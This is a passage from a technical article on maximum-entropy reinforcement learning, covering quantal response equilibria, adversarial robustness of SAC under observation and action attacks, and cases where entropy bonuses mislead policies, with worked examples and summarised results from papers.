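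Suppose the row player trains with an entropy bonus against an opponent who chooses columns by coin toss. Row one is worth 0.5 and row two is worth 0, so at α = 1 the softmax policy chooses row one 62% of the time. If the opponent then switches to column two, this policy earns −0.24, less than the row player would get by choosing rows by coin toss. As with the blocked puck, no other temperature solves the problem, because the policy's guaranteed payoff is below 0 at every α and falls towards −1 as α goes to zero.

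Training against a perfect opponent doesn't help either. In equilibrium the column player chooses column one 40% of the time, which makes both rows worth 0.2. Because the rows are tied, the entropy bonus leads to an even split at any temperature, not the 40:60 split that guarantees 0.2. The equilibrium proportions leave the opponent with no good reply, and they can't be worked out from the values of the agent's own actions against one particular opponent.

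Wang and colleagues say that agents in zero-sum games need diverse strategies to stay robust against adaptive opponents. Every fixed choice does badly in this game, which supports their claim in one respect. But the 62:38 mixture has more entropy than many safer policies. For example, choosing row one 35% of the time guarantees 0.05 with slightly less entropy, 0.65 nats instead of 0.66.

### When both players have an entropy bonus

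In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey described an equilibrium between imperfect players. In its most common form, the logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's policy is a softmax over the average payoffs of its actions against the other player's actual policy. In a zero-sum game, this is the point where neither player can gain by changing its policy when both receive an entropy bonus.

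Let q be the probability of column one. For the game above, the conditions are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5q − 2)/α))

q = 1 / (1 + exp((5p − 2)/α)).

Solving them gives the following policies for the row player:

| α | Probability of row one | Guarantee | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.511 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.198 | 0.002 |

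Lowering the temperature α helps here, although it hurt the player who trained against a fixed opponent. If the row player plays row one too often, the column player shifts to column two, and the row player has to adjust. At the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a player can gain at most α times the entropy of its policy by switching to the best single action. With two actions, this gain is at most about 0.69α, so it shrinks to zero as α does.

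Some games make the entropy bonus look better than it is. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is to choose each move one third of the time, which is also the policy with the highest entropy, so the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is the same as the Nash equilibrium at every temperature. In most games, the equilibrium gives moves uneven probabilities, and a constant bonus moves both players away from it.

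Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, extended soft Q-learning to games with many steps. They wanted computer opponents whose strength a designer can adjust, because people lose interest in a game they cannot win. Their method penalises each player for moving away from a uniform policy, and a separate parameter, β, sets the strength of each player's penalty. A large negative β for the opponent gives a nearly perfect adversary, zero gives a random player, and a large positive β gives a nearly perfect teammate. They proved that the game has a single value whichever player optimises first, and that repeated updates converge to it.

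However, their formula for the player's policy does not fit simultaneous moves. It values each action a of the player at

(1/β) log Σ_b ρ(b) exp(β Q(a, b)),

where b is the opponent's action and ρ is the uniform policy. For a nearly perfect adversary, this is the lowest payoff that any reply to a could produce, as if the opponent saw the move before answering. In the game above, both rows would then be worth −1, and the player would choose between them evenly. With simultaneous moves, the player should average Q(a, b) over the opponent's policy, as in the QRE.

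### Getting to the equilibrium

Learning can fail even when an equilibrium exists, because each player keeps reacting to the other's last change. Without regularisation, simultaneous gradient steps in a zero-sum game may cycle or spiral outwards, and the entropy bonus can stop this.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove this for an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player's new policy maximises

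E[q(a)] − α KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_old).

Here q(a) is the current value of action a, and η is the step size. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one. The middle term pulls it towards a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, this pull is an entropy bonus. With a finite list of actions, the solution is

π_new ∝ [ π_old × ρ^(αη) × exp(ηq) ]^(1/(1+αη)).

If the step size η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, the KL divergence from the QRE to the players' policies shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step. In the game above, L is 2, so the theorem guarantees a hundredfold reduction in about 21 steps at α = 1 and about 1,850 steps at α = 0.1. Lowering the temperature α brings the QRE closer to the Nash equilibrium but can make it much slower to reach.

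The proof covers games with a single decision, and longer games if the players' policies are expressed in terms of whole sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning agents usually update their policy separately at each decision point, and for that version Sokota and colleagues rely on experiments. In small games such as Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, that version performed competitively with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games with hidden information. A version with neural networks also reduced an approximate measure of exploitability in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a small form of Dark Hex, two games in which players cannot see all of each other's moves.

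The players can get from the QRE to the Nash equilibrium either by gradually lowering the temperature or by keeping α fixed and replacing each player's magnet from time to time with that player's latest policy. Once the magnets are at the equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same value, so the policies stay there.

In the game above, keeping α = 1 and moving both magnets to each new solution raises the row player's guarantee from 0.02 to 0.14 in the second round. After six rounds, the player chooses row one 39.8% of the time and the guarantee is 0.19. The guarantee falls slightly between the third and fourth rounds because the two policies spiral towards the equilibrium.

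*NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning such games, combines magnetic mirror descent, using a fixed uniform magnet, with PPO's clipped updates. It notes that this combination settles at a QRE, so the policy remains somewhat exploitable however long it trains. It also states that no convergence results are known for the algorithm when the magnet moves or the temperature falls.

All these results require the opponent to learn too. In an ordinary environment, as in most of the robot experiments, an agent that trains with an entropy bonus has no opponent to correct how often it uses each mode.

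### An opponent who hides its intentions

*Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2019) tests soft Q-learning against opponents that try to deceive the agent. The simulated agent guards a checkpoint and must work out whether an approaching stranger is neutral or hostile. In each of ten rounds, it gives a hand signal, uses a loudspeaker or fires a flare, and the stranger then stops or moves closer.

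A neutral stranger stops 60% of the time after a hand signal, 75% after the loudspeaker and 90% after a flare. The agent earns reward for becoming certain whether the stranger is hostile, but using these actions on a neutral stranger loses it 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. A hostile stranger wants to get close quickly, and may imitate a neutral one to avoid detection.

Shen and How trained the agent with a temperature of 0.25 against hostile strangers that varied in how rational and how deceptive they were. They compared it with a planner that computes a deterministic policy and allows for small errors in its model of the stranger. They then tested both against two adversaries that were new to both.

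One adversary used soft Q-learning to find a policy against the agent, and could see how suspicious the agent was. The MaxEnt agent did slightly better than the planner at every setting. Shen and How think this advantage probably came from training on a variety of opponents.

The other adversary followed a fixed rule. After a hand signal or the loudspeaker, it stopped if the agent's suspicion was above a threshold and advanced otherwise. After a flare, it always advanced. The MaxEnt agent ended up much more confident than the planner that this adversary was hostile. Shen and How attribute the planner's failure to its predictability. The planner gave hand signals when its suspicion was low, used the loudspeaker otherwise and never fired a flare, so the adversary could keep the planner's suspicion low.

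The policy's randomness may have mattered less than its use of the flare. The adversary's rule depends only on the agent's current suspicion and the action it just took, so the adversary never has to predict the agent's next action. This adversary always advances after a flare, while neutral strangers do so only one time in ten, so a flare is a good way to tell them apart. A deterministic policy that fired a few flares at fixed times might also have exposed the adversary.

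The study also doesn't test the same agent trained on the same range of opponents with little or no entropy bonus, which would be the most useful comparison. Its results are encouraging for the whole method, but they cannot show how much the bonus contributes. The advantage was smallest against the adversary that learned from the agent's policy.

### Misled by a false state

When an adversary falsifies the agent's observations, the policy still randomises, but it favours actions that would be good in the state it was shown. Suppose turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0, and the adversary shows the agent a state in which these values are reversed. At temperature α = 0.1, the agent turns right more than 99.99% of the time. At α = 1, it still turns right 73% of the time and earns 0.27 on average. Without the attack, it would earn 0.73 on average at α = 1 and almost 1 at α = 0.1.

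A high temperature can help when the false state is similar to the true one. If no action's soft Q-value differs by more than δ between the two states, the softmax formula implies that no action's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2δ/α). For δ = 0.1, this factor is 1.22 at α = 1, but about 485 million at α = 0.01. The limit is of little use if the learned Q-function changes abruptly between similar states, as a neural network's output can.

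The consequences of a mistake matter too. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. Someone who can see clearly may prefer the short bridge, but in fog the wide one is safer. An entropy bonus can encourage this caution, as with the path near a ledge. But the agent's own action noise is random, while an adversary can choose a false position that steers the agent towards the edge at every step.

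### SAC under attack

Nakanishi and colleagues measured how much return SAC loses to such attacks on four simulated robots. The attacker could change each observed quantity by up to 0.15 for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.05 for Walker2d. The attacks ranged from random noise to changes chosen by adversaries trained with reinforcement learning to lower the agent's return.

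They compared plain SAC with two versions designed to resist these attacks. SA-SAC adds a penalty when a small change in the observation causes a large change in the policy. EpsA-SAC, their own method, includes an adversary in SAC's updates. Each update uses two nearby false states, a random one and the most harmful one a search finds, and gives more weight to the harmful one as training goes on. Both versions keep SAC's entropy bonus.

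The table gives the median return over 16 training runs without an attack, followed by the lowest median under any of seven disturbances:

| Task | Plain SAC | SA-SAC | EpsA-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,111 / −1,140 | 7,769 / 1,065 | 7,682 / 4,279 |
| Hopper | 3,278 / 1,840 | 3,191 / 3,097 | 3,310 / 3,149 |
| Walker2d | 5,588 / 2,253 | 6,056 / 5,169 | 5,929 / 5,135 |
| Ant | 5,379 / −542 | 5,692 / 710 | 5,957 / 2,052 |

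Plain SAC lost all its return under attack on HalfCheetah and Ant. Random noise alone cut its median return to 4,548 and 1,908 respectively, so it was fragile even without an intelligent attacker. When nobody attacked them, both robust versions had returns about 40% lower than plain SAC's on HalfCheetah, but little or no lower on the other three tasks.

Plain SAC kept a larger share of its return on Hopper than on the other tasks, and it had also trained with more entropy on Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues raised the entropy target for that task to 0.2 nats across all three action dimensions because the usual target of −3 made training unstable. For a bell curve, this means a standard deviation of about 0.26 per dimension instead of 0.09. The extra randomness may have helped, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

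The entropy bonus did not protect Hopper against larger errors. In a separate test, Nakanishi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 to Hopper's observations, and plain SAC's median return fell from 3,278 to 1,408. When the attacker drew 64 noisy observations at each step and used the most harmful one, the median return fell to 20.

A second method from the same paper, SofA-SAC, trains with a weaker attacker of this kind. It chooses among the 64 noisy observations with a softmax that favours low values, so the attacker has its own temperature. Against an attacker at the temperature used in training, the median return on Hopper was 3,160, almost as high as without an attack. Against a stronger attacker that always picked the worst observation, it was 568, lower than SA-SAC's 1,416.

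Random noise was a poor substitute for an adversary during training. On HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues trained one version of SofA-SAC with a single noisy observation per update instead of 64, and another in which the attacker barely favoured harmful observations. Both earned more than the full method when there was no attack, but less under strong attacks.

### Softening the adversary as well

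A year later, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. Training an agent and an adversary in turn is slow because each change in one makes the other's experience out of date. The paper's method, VALT-SAC, does not train a separate value function for the adversary. The agent and adversary have opposite goals, so the adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed.

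The agent receives an entropy bonus, while the adversary pays a penalty for moving away from a given distribution of noise. In one version, VALT-SOFT, the adversary chooses a false state s̃ with probability proportional to

p(s̃|s) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α_attack),

where p is the noise distribution and V(s, s̃) is the agent's value if the true state is s and it sees s̃. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with a search for the worst false state, like EpsA-SAC.

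The 2025 experiments also include SAC-PPO, which alternates between training a SAC agent and a PPO adversary. The table gives the average return over 20 episodes without an attack, then the lowest average under any attack. Each result comes from the median training run. For Ant, SAC-PPO uses a modified adversary.

| Task | Plain SAC | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
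| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

On every task except Hopper, both VALT methods withstood the worst attack much better than plain SAC and SAC-PPO. They also needed far less experience than SAC-PPO, for example 1 million steps instead of 6 million on HalfCheetah. But on Walker2d, the simpler smoothness penalty from the 2024 comparison did best, and its lowest average was 5,180.

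Nakanishi and colleagues hypothesise that VALT works better than alternating training because its objective resembles that of a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which is easier to find than an exact Nash equilibrium. This fits the theory of magnetic mirror descent, in which regularising both players makes learning converge. However, SAC-PPO differs from VALT in more than the adversary's penalty, so other differences could explain the result.

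They also say that SAC-based methods, including plain SAC, tend to be robust on Hopper and Walker2d, and cite Eysenbach and Levine's theory of MaxEnt RL. Their results for plain SAC support this on Hopper but not on Walker2d, where its return fell from 5,866 to 337. On Hopper, ordinary PPO's return fell to 871 under its worst attack, while plain SAC's was still 2,979. But the two algorithms differ in many ways, and neither paper reports results for SAC without its entropy bonus.

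The connection to the theory is also indirect. Nakanishi and colleagues argue that a false observation changes the dynamics as the agent perceives them. But in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, the agent sees the true state after each altered transition and can respond to it. An agent given false observations responds to a state it isn't in, while its reward still depends on the true state.

### Interference with the motors

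An adversary who disturbs the agent's actions leaves the agent's observations intact, so the agent can still see the results and try to correct them. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* with a simulated robot claw that has to turn an object by 180° within 40 steps. The motors carry out the agent's command plus the adversary's output multiplied by a factor the experimenters choose. Before scaling, both the command and the adversary's output lie between −1 and 1 for each joint.

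Jian and colleagues' method, Adv-SAC, trains an agent and an adversary in turn, each with an entropy bonus. They trained with a disturbance size of 0.6, then tested the agent and plain SAC on a range of sizes. Both agents did the task below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, only the adversarially trained agent succeeded. Both failed above 0.8.

Plain SAC performed much better under random noise than against an adversary. In one demonstration at size 0.8, it turned the object about 150° under random noise but could do nothing useful under attack. The adversarially trained agent completed the turn under random noise and turned the object about 120° under attack. The comparison favours this agent somewhat, because it had trained against earlier versions of the same adversary.

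Random pushes largely cancel out, which helps explain the difference. Over 40 steps, the average of independent disturbances drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is typically about 0.09 in magnitude, while an adversary can push a joint in the same direction at full strength every time. The entropy bonus gives an agent practice with its own independent random deviations, but not with a sustained push in the most harmful direction.

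## When does the entropy bonus lead to worse behaviour?

The entropy bonus does harm when a good result depends on precise actions, while a worse result lets the agent act almost at random. The agent may then choose the worse result because it earns a larger entropy bonus there. This choice can be optimal under the MaxEnt objective, in which case more exploration or data will not correct it. Lowering the temperature often will, but it also removes some of the randomness that helped policies cope with altered environments.

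### A good state that demands precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates the problem with a task of two decisions. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 (a tenth of the range) earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that maximises only reward goes to the good state, picks an action near zero and earns 1.

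With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft Q-values at the first decision are:

towards the good state: 0.99 × log(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) = −0.603

towards the bad state: 0.99 × log(2e⁻¹) = −0.304.

The factors 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the action intervals. In the bad state, the agent can act uniformly at random, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the good state, it has to stay within an interval of width 0.2, so its entropy is at most ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. The entropy difference of 2.30 outweighs the reward difference of 2.

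The exact optimum is a softmax policy, so it goes to the bad state 57% of the time and earns −0.15 on average. SAC did worse. The mean of its Gaussian policy settled among the actions that lead to the bad state, so a robot that used the mean action would earn −1 every time. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

The Gaussian shape made the problem worse. SAC's policy in the good state narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.027, which kept its tails away from the −20 but left it with less entropy than a uniform choice over the safe interval. Recalculating the soft Q-values from the policies that SAC learned gives about −1.20 for the good state and −0.31 for the bad one. The paper's values are −1.70 and −0.49, so the bad state has the higher value in both cases.

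The exact calculation assumes that the agent knows every reward and transition, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent has tried. But it does depend on the temperature and on the penalty for a near miss. Below α = 0.87 the agent prefers the good state, and at α = 0.2 it chooses the bad one only about 0.05% of the time. If the penalty for a miss in the good state were 1 instead of 20, the agent would prefer the good state even at α = 1, because imprecision there would reduce its reward much less.

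### How large the loss can be

A low temperature makes such traps smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose that only a fraction f of the actions succeed in the good state, that the others are disastrous, and that all actions are equally good in the bad state. The MaxEnt agent then prefers the bad state whenever the difference in reward is less than α ln(1/f). With f = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this limit is 0.46, so a bad state that earned 0.6 would beat a good state that earned 1. The limit grows with the number of motors, reaching 1.84 if each of four motors has to stay within a tenth of its range.

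Zhang and colleagues also show how to build a trap into an existing task. They choose a state and insert a new state before each state that can follow it. In each new state, actions in one interval, of width w₁, lead on as before. Actions in a second interval, of width w₂, end the episode with a final reward. If continuing is worth Q₁ and stopping is worth Q₂, the new state's soft value is

V = α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) ).

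As long as Q₂ is below Q₁, an agent that maximises only reward always continues. A small extra reward makes up for the delay, so the agent's best policy stays the same. For the MaxEnt agent, however, the designer can give V any value by adjusting the widths and the final reward. For example, a very small w₁ makes an excellent continuation look poor.

According to their theorem, the designer can use this freedom to give the MaxEnt-optimal policy any distribution in the chosen state without affecting the policy in the other original states. Doing this in every state produces a task where the MaxEnt-optimal policy earns only as much as the worst policy in the original task, while the policy that maximizes reward alone earns as much as before.

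The theorem is somewhat too broad. The inserted states depend only on where an action leads, so they cannot change the agent's choice between two actions that lead to the same state. If every action leads to the same next state and only the immediate rewards differ, the softmax policy does not change. This exception matters little for motor commands, which usually lead to different states.

A more practical limit on the construction is the widths it needs. To reverse a difference in value of 10 at α = 0.2 in a single state, one set of actions must be e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as wide as the other. Over 100 decisions, ignoring discounting, a width ratio of 1.65 at each decision is enough. The bonus is therefore more likely to cause a large loss in a task that needs moderate precision all the time than in one that needs extreme precision once.

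### Robots that needed precise control

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with a fixed α of 0.2 to PPO without an entropy bonus on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor along a path and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better on Hopper, Acrobot (swinging up and balancing a two-link arm) and Obstacle2D (getting round a wall).

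On the quadrotor, SAC quickly learned a simplified version of the task in which it set only the thrust and pitch. When it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO succeeded.

To find out what the entropy bonus contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained a second Q-network on SAC's data without the bonus. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, this network's Q-values were high only for a small region of actions that braked and steered back. SAC's soft Q-values were high across a broad region, and SAC chose an action near the middle of it that took the vehicle further off course. PPO chose an action in the small region.

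In Obstacle2D, a similar distortion was useful. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal, so PPO trained it to move up to the wall. Its policy narrowed before it found a way round, and it stayed there. SAC's soft Q-values drew the agent towards the ends of the wall.

Comparing SAC with PPO does not isolate the effect of entropy. SAC learns a Q-function from a large store of old experience, whereas PPO learns from recent attempts. In these experiments, the two also used different batch sizes and activation functions, and usually different learning rates. These differences might explain why either algorithm did better on some of the tasks.

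A modified version of SAC gives a better comparison. SAC-AdaEnt trains both Q-networks and uses the ordinary one to update the policy wherever the two disagree strongly. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation:

| Task | SAC, α = 0.2 | SAC, automatic α | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
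| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

SAC-AdaEnt improved on plain SAC in both precise tasks. If the standard deviations are across five training runs, the improvement is about twice its standard error on the quadrotor and 1.5 times on the vehicle. The same change helped soft Q-learning on both tasks. Together these results support the explanation, though each is fairly weak evidence by itself.

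The method is unlikely to work as a general remedy, and Zhang and colleagues do not propose it as one. It needs a good approximation of both Q-functions in every state, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions. It also measures disagreement by cosine similarity, which can miss a reversal in how actions are ranked. If one network gives two actions values of −100 and −101 and the other gives them −101 and −100, the rankings are opposite, but the similarity is 0.99995.

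### Entropy from later decisions

SAC's policy update includes the entropy of the current choice, and its critic adds the entropy of later choices to the soft Q-function. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) separated these two uses of entropy in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* with SACLite, which leaves entropy out of SAC's critic. In the two-decision task at α = 1, an exact version of SACLite would choose the good state 88% of the time, because the ordinary Q-values are about 0.99 and −0.99.

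In one test, an agent on a chain of five positions loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the right-hand end. Only a tenth of the action range moves it right. At α = 0.2, choosing actions uniformly at random earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so each step gives a net reward of about 0.09 and the agent does better by never finishing. Over nine training runs, SAC with a fixed α made almost no progress, while SACLite learned the task. SAC with an adjustable α also learned it, but more slowly.

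The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged walker. Falling over ended the episode with a penalty of 100, so the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground until time ran out, collecting entropy bonuses. The bonuses had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still having difficulty unlearning this behaviour at 2 million.

The agent may also learn to end episodes too early, because a precise policy can have negative entropy, which turns the bonus into a penalty for every step the agent stays active. Yu and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the average bonus, which removes this incentive, but SACLite still did better than this variant on the harder of two walking tasks.

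In a larger set of control tasks, they report that SAC without entropy in the critic (SACLite) performed as well as or better than the full version and was at least as robust. The theory makes this robustness hard to explain, because the guarantees for MaxEnt RL apply to the full objective, which includes the entropy of later decisions, and SACLite does not maximise that objective. Its robustness may come from training with random actions instead.

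### Setting the temperature

The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and also changes as the agent improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* replaces the fixed temperature with a target for entropy. The agent maximises its return subject to an average entropy of at least H̄, and α becomes the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. SAC adjusts α by gradient descent on

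J(α) = α (H(π) − H̄),

which lowers α when the policy's entropy is above the target and raises it when the entropy is below.

The entropy target applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in some states and much more random in others. Suppose an agent spends half its time in states where the peak of the soft Q-function has a width of 0.1, and half in states where the width is 1. To reach an average entropy of −1 nat, the usual target for a single action dimension, α has to be about 0.08. The policy then has a standard deviation of 0.03 in the first kind of state and 0.28 in the second.

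But the same α multiplies the entropy of later decisions, so the agent still has a reason to seek out states where precision doesn't matter. This may be why automatic tuning gave mixed results in the table above, where it seemed to help on the vehicle but not on the quadrotor or Hopper. Automatic tuning worked well on all the benchmark tasks in the 2018 paper, but those scores measure the return of the mean action in an unchanged environment, so they don't show whether the chosen temperature makes a policy robust.

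Another option is to start with a high temperature for exploration and lower it later. However, habits that the agent forms at a high temperature can remain after it is lowered, as the walker shows. The final policy will also have lost most of its variety, as the fine-tuned robots had in 2017.

### Giving bad actions zero probability

A softmax policy gives every bad action some probability, and with many bad actions these small amounts add up. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, avoid this by replacing Shannon entropy with a form of Tsallis entropy,

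½ (1 − Σₐ π(a)²).

For a single choice, the same calculation that produced the softmax policy now gives

π(a) = max( r(a)/α − τ, 0 ),

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In longer tasks, a Q-function that includes the Tsallis bonus takes the place of r. An action can have zero probability because the slope of this bonus stays finite as π(a) approaches zero, while the slope of Shannon entropy becomes infinite.

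For the earlier example of four actions with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0, the two policies at α = 1 are:

| Policy | Probabilities of the four actions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.31, 0.31, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Sparse | 0.37, 0.37, 0.27, 0 | 0.97 |

If we add a thousand more actions with a reward of 0, the softmax policy chooses a zero-reward action 99% of the time, but the sparse policy does not change. At α = 0.1, the sparse policy chooses the two best actions equally often and never chooses the third, which the softmax policy still chooses 16% of the time.

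Lee and colleagues prove that the sparse policy falls short of the best possible return by at most α/(2(1 − γ)), however many actions there are. The limit for the softmax policy is α log n/(1 − γ), which grows with the number of actions n. Part of this advantage comes from a weaker bonus, since the Tsallis term never exceeds ½ while Shannon entropy can reach log n. A fair experiment therefore has to tune α separately for each policy.

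In *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) compared Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy, which produces sparse policies, on tasks such as copying a sequence of characters. Shannon entropy gave better results when there were few possible characters, perhaps because it encouraged more exploration. Tsallis entropy did better as the number of characters grew. It also learned faster and got more reward on HalfCheetah, where they divided the continuous actions into 729 or 15,625 combinations.

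On HalfCheetah, the sparse policy quickly became almost deterministic, while the softmax policy's most likely action rarely had an average probability above 0.75. A Tsallis bonus can keep several good actions, but the setting with the highest reward may keep only one. The sparse policy also drops useful alternatives more readily than the softmax policy. In the blocked-puck example, the sparse policy at α = 1 always takes the left route and has a worst-case return of 0, compared with about 2.4 for the softmax policy.

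The reward guarantee does not disappear with Tsallis entropy, but the adversary changes. The theorem that Husain and colleagues proved covers this bonus too. For a single choice, and apart from a constant, the agent's objective equals

the minimum over r′ of [ π·r′ + ‖r − r′‖²/(2α) ].

The adversary incurs a penalty for the squared distance between the old and new rewards, and its best response is to lower each action's reward by απ(a), which is never more than α. Against this adversary, a deterministic policy can be the best defence when one action is better than the others by at least α, so the sparse policy can safely drop the others. That defence does not protect against a barrier that cuts the left route's reward from 10 to 0.

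### Precision against robustness

The choice that looked like a mistake in the two-decision task would be sensible if the agent's motors were unreliable. Going to the good state is better than a certain −1 only if the agent misses the safe interval less than 2/21, or 9.5%, of the time. If it aims for the centre and its motors add Gaussian errors, the standard deviation of those errors has to be below about 0.06. A MaxEnt agent at α = 1 avoids the good state whether or not its motors are reliable, so it may give up reward for protection it doesn't need.

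The amount of randomness that gets an agent round an unexpected obstacle can be far too much for the original task. In the earlier calculation, a puck needed a typical drift of about 65 millimetres to have a reasonable chance of missing a 13-centimetre barrier. If the original task is to send the puck through a 4-centimetre gate at the same distance, a policy with that much drift succeeds only 24% of the time. A policy with a typical drift of 7 millimetres succeeds more than 99% of the time, but it will almost always hit the barrier if someone puts it there.

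MaxEnt RL can reduce this conflict by varying the policy's spread from state to state, as it did near the danger zone in the navigation experiment. This works if the agent needs precision in one part of the task and variety in another, but not if the same movement has to be precise enough for the gate and varied enough for the barrier. A single temperature may also be too high for some parts of a task and too low for others.

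Whether the agent can recover from an error seems to matter as much as how precise it has to be. Inserting a peg is a precise task, yet the policy with more entropy tolerated larger shifts of the hole. If the peg misses, the robot can slide it across the surface and try again, so random movements do little harm. A quadrotor that sets its rotors wrongly may lose control before it can correct the mistake.
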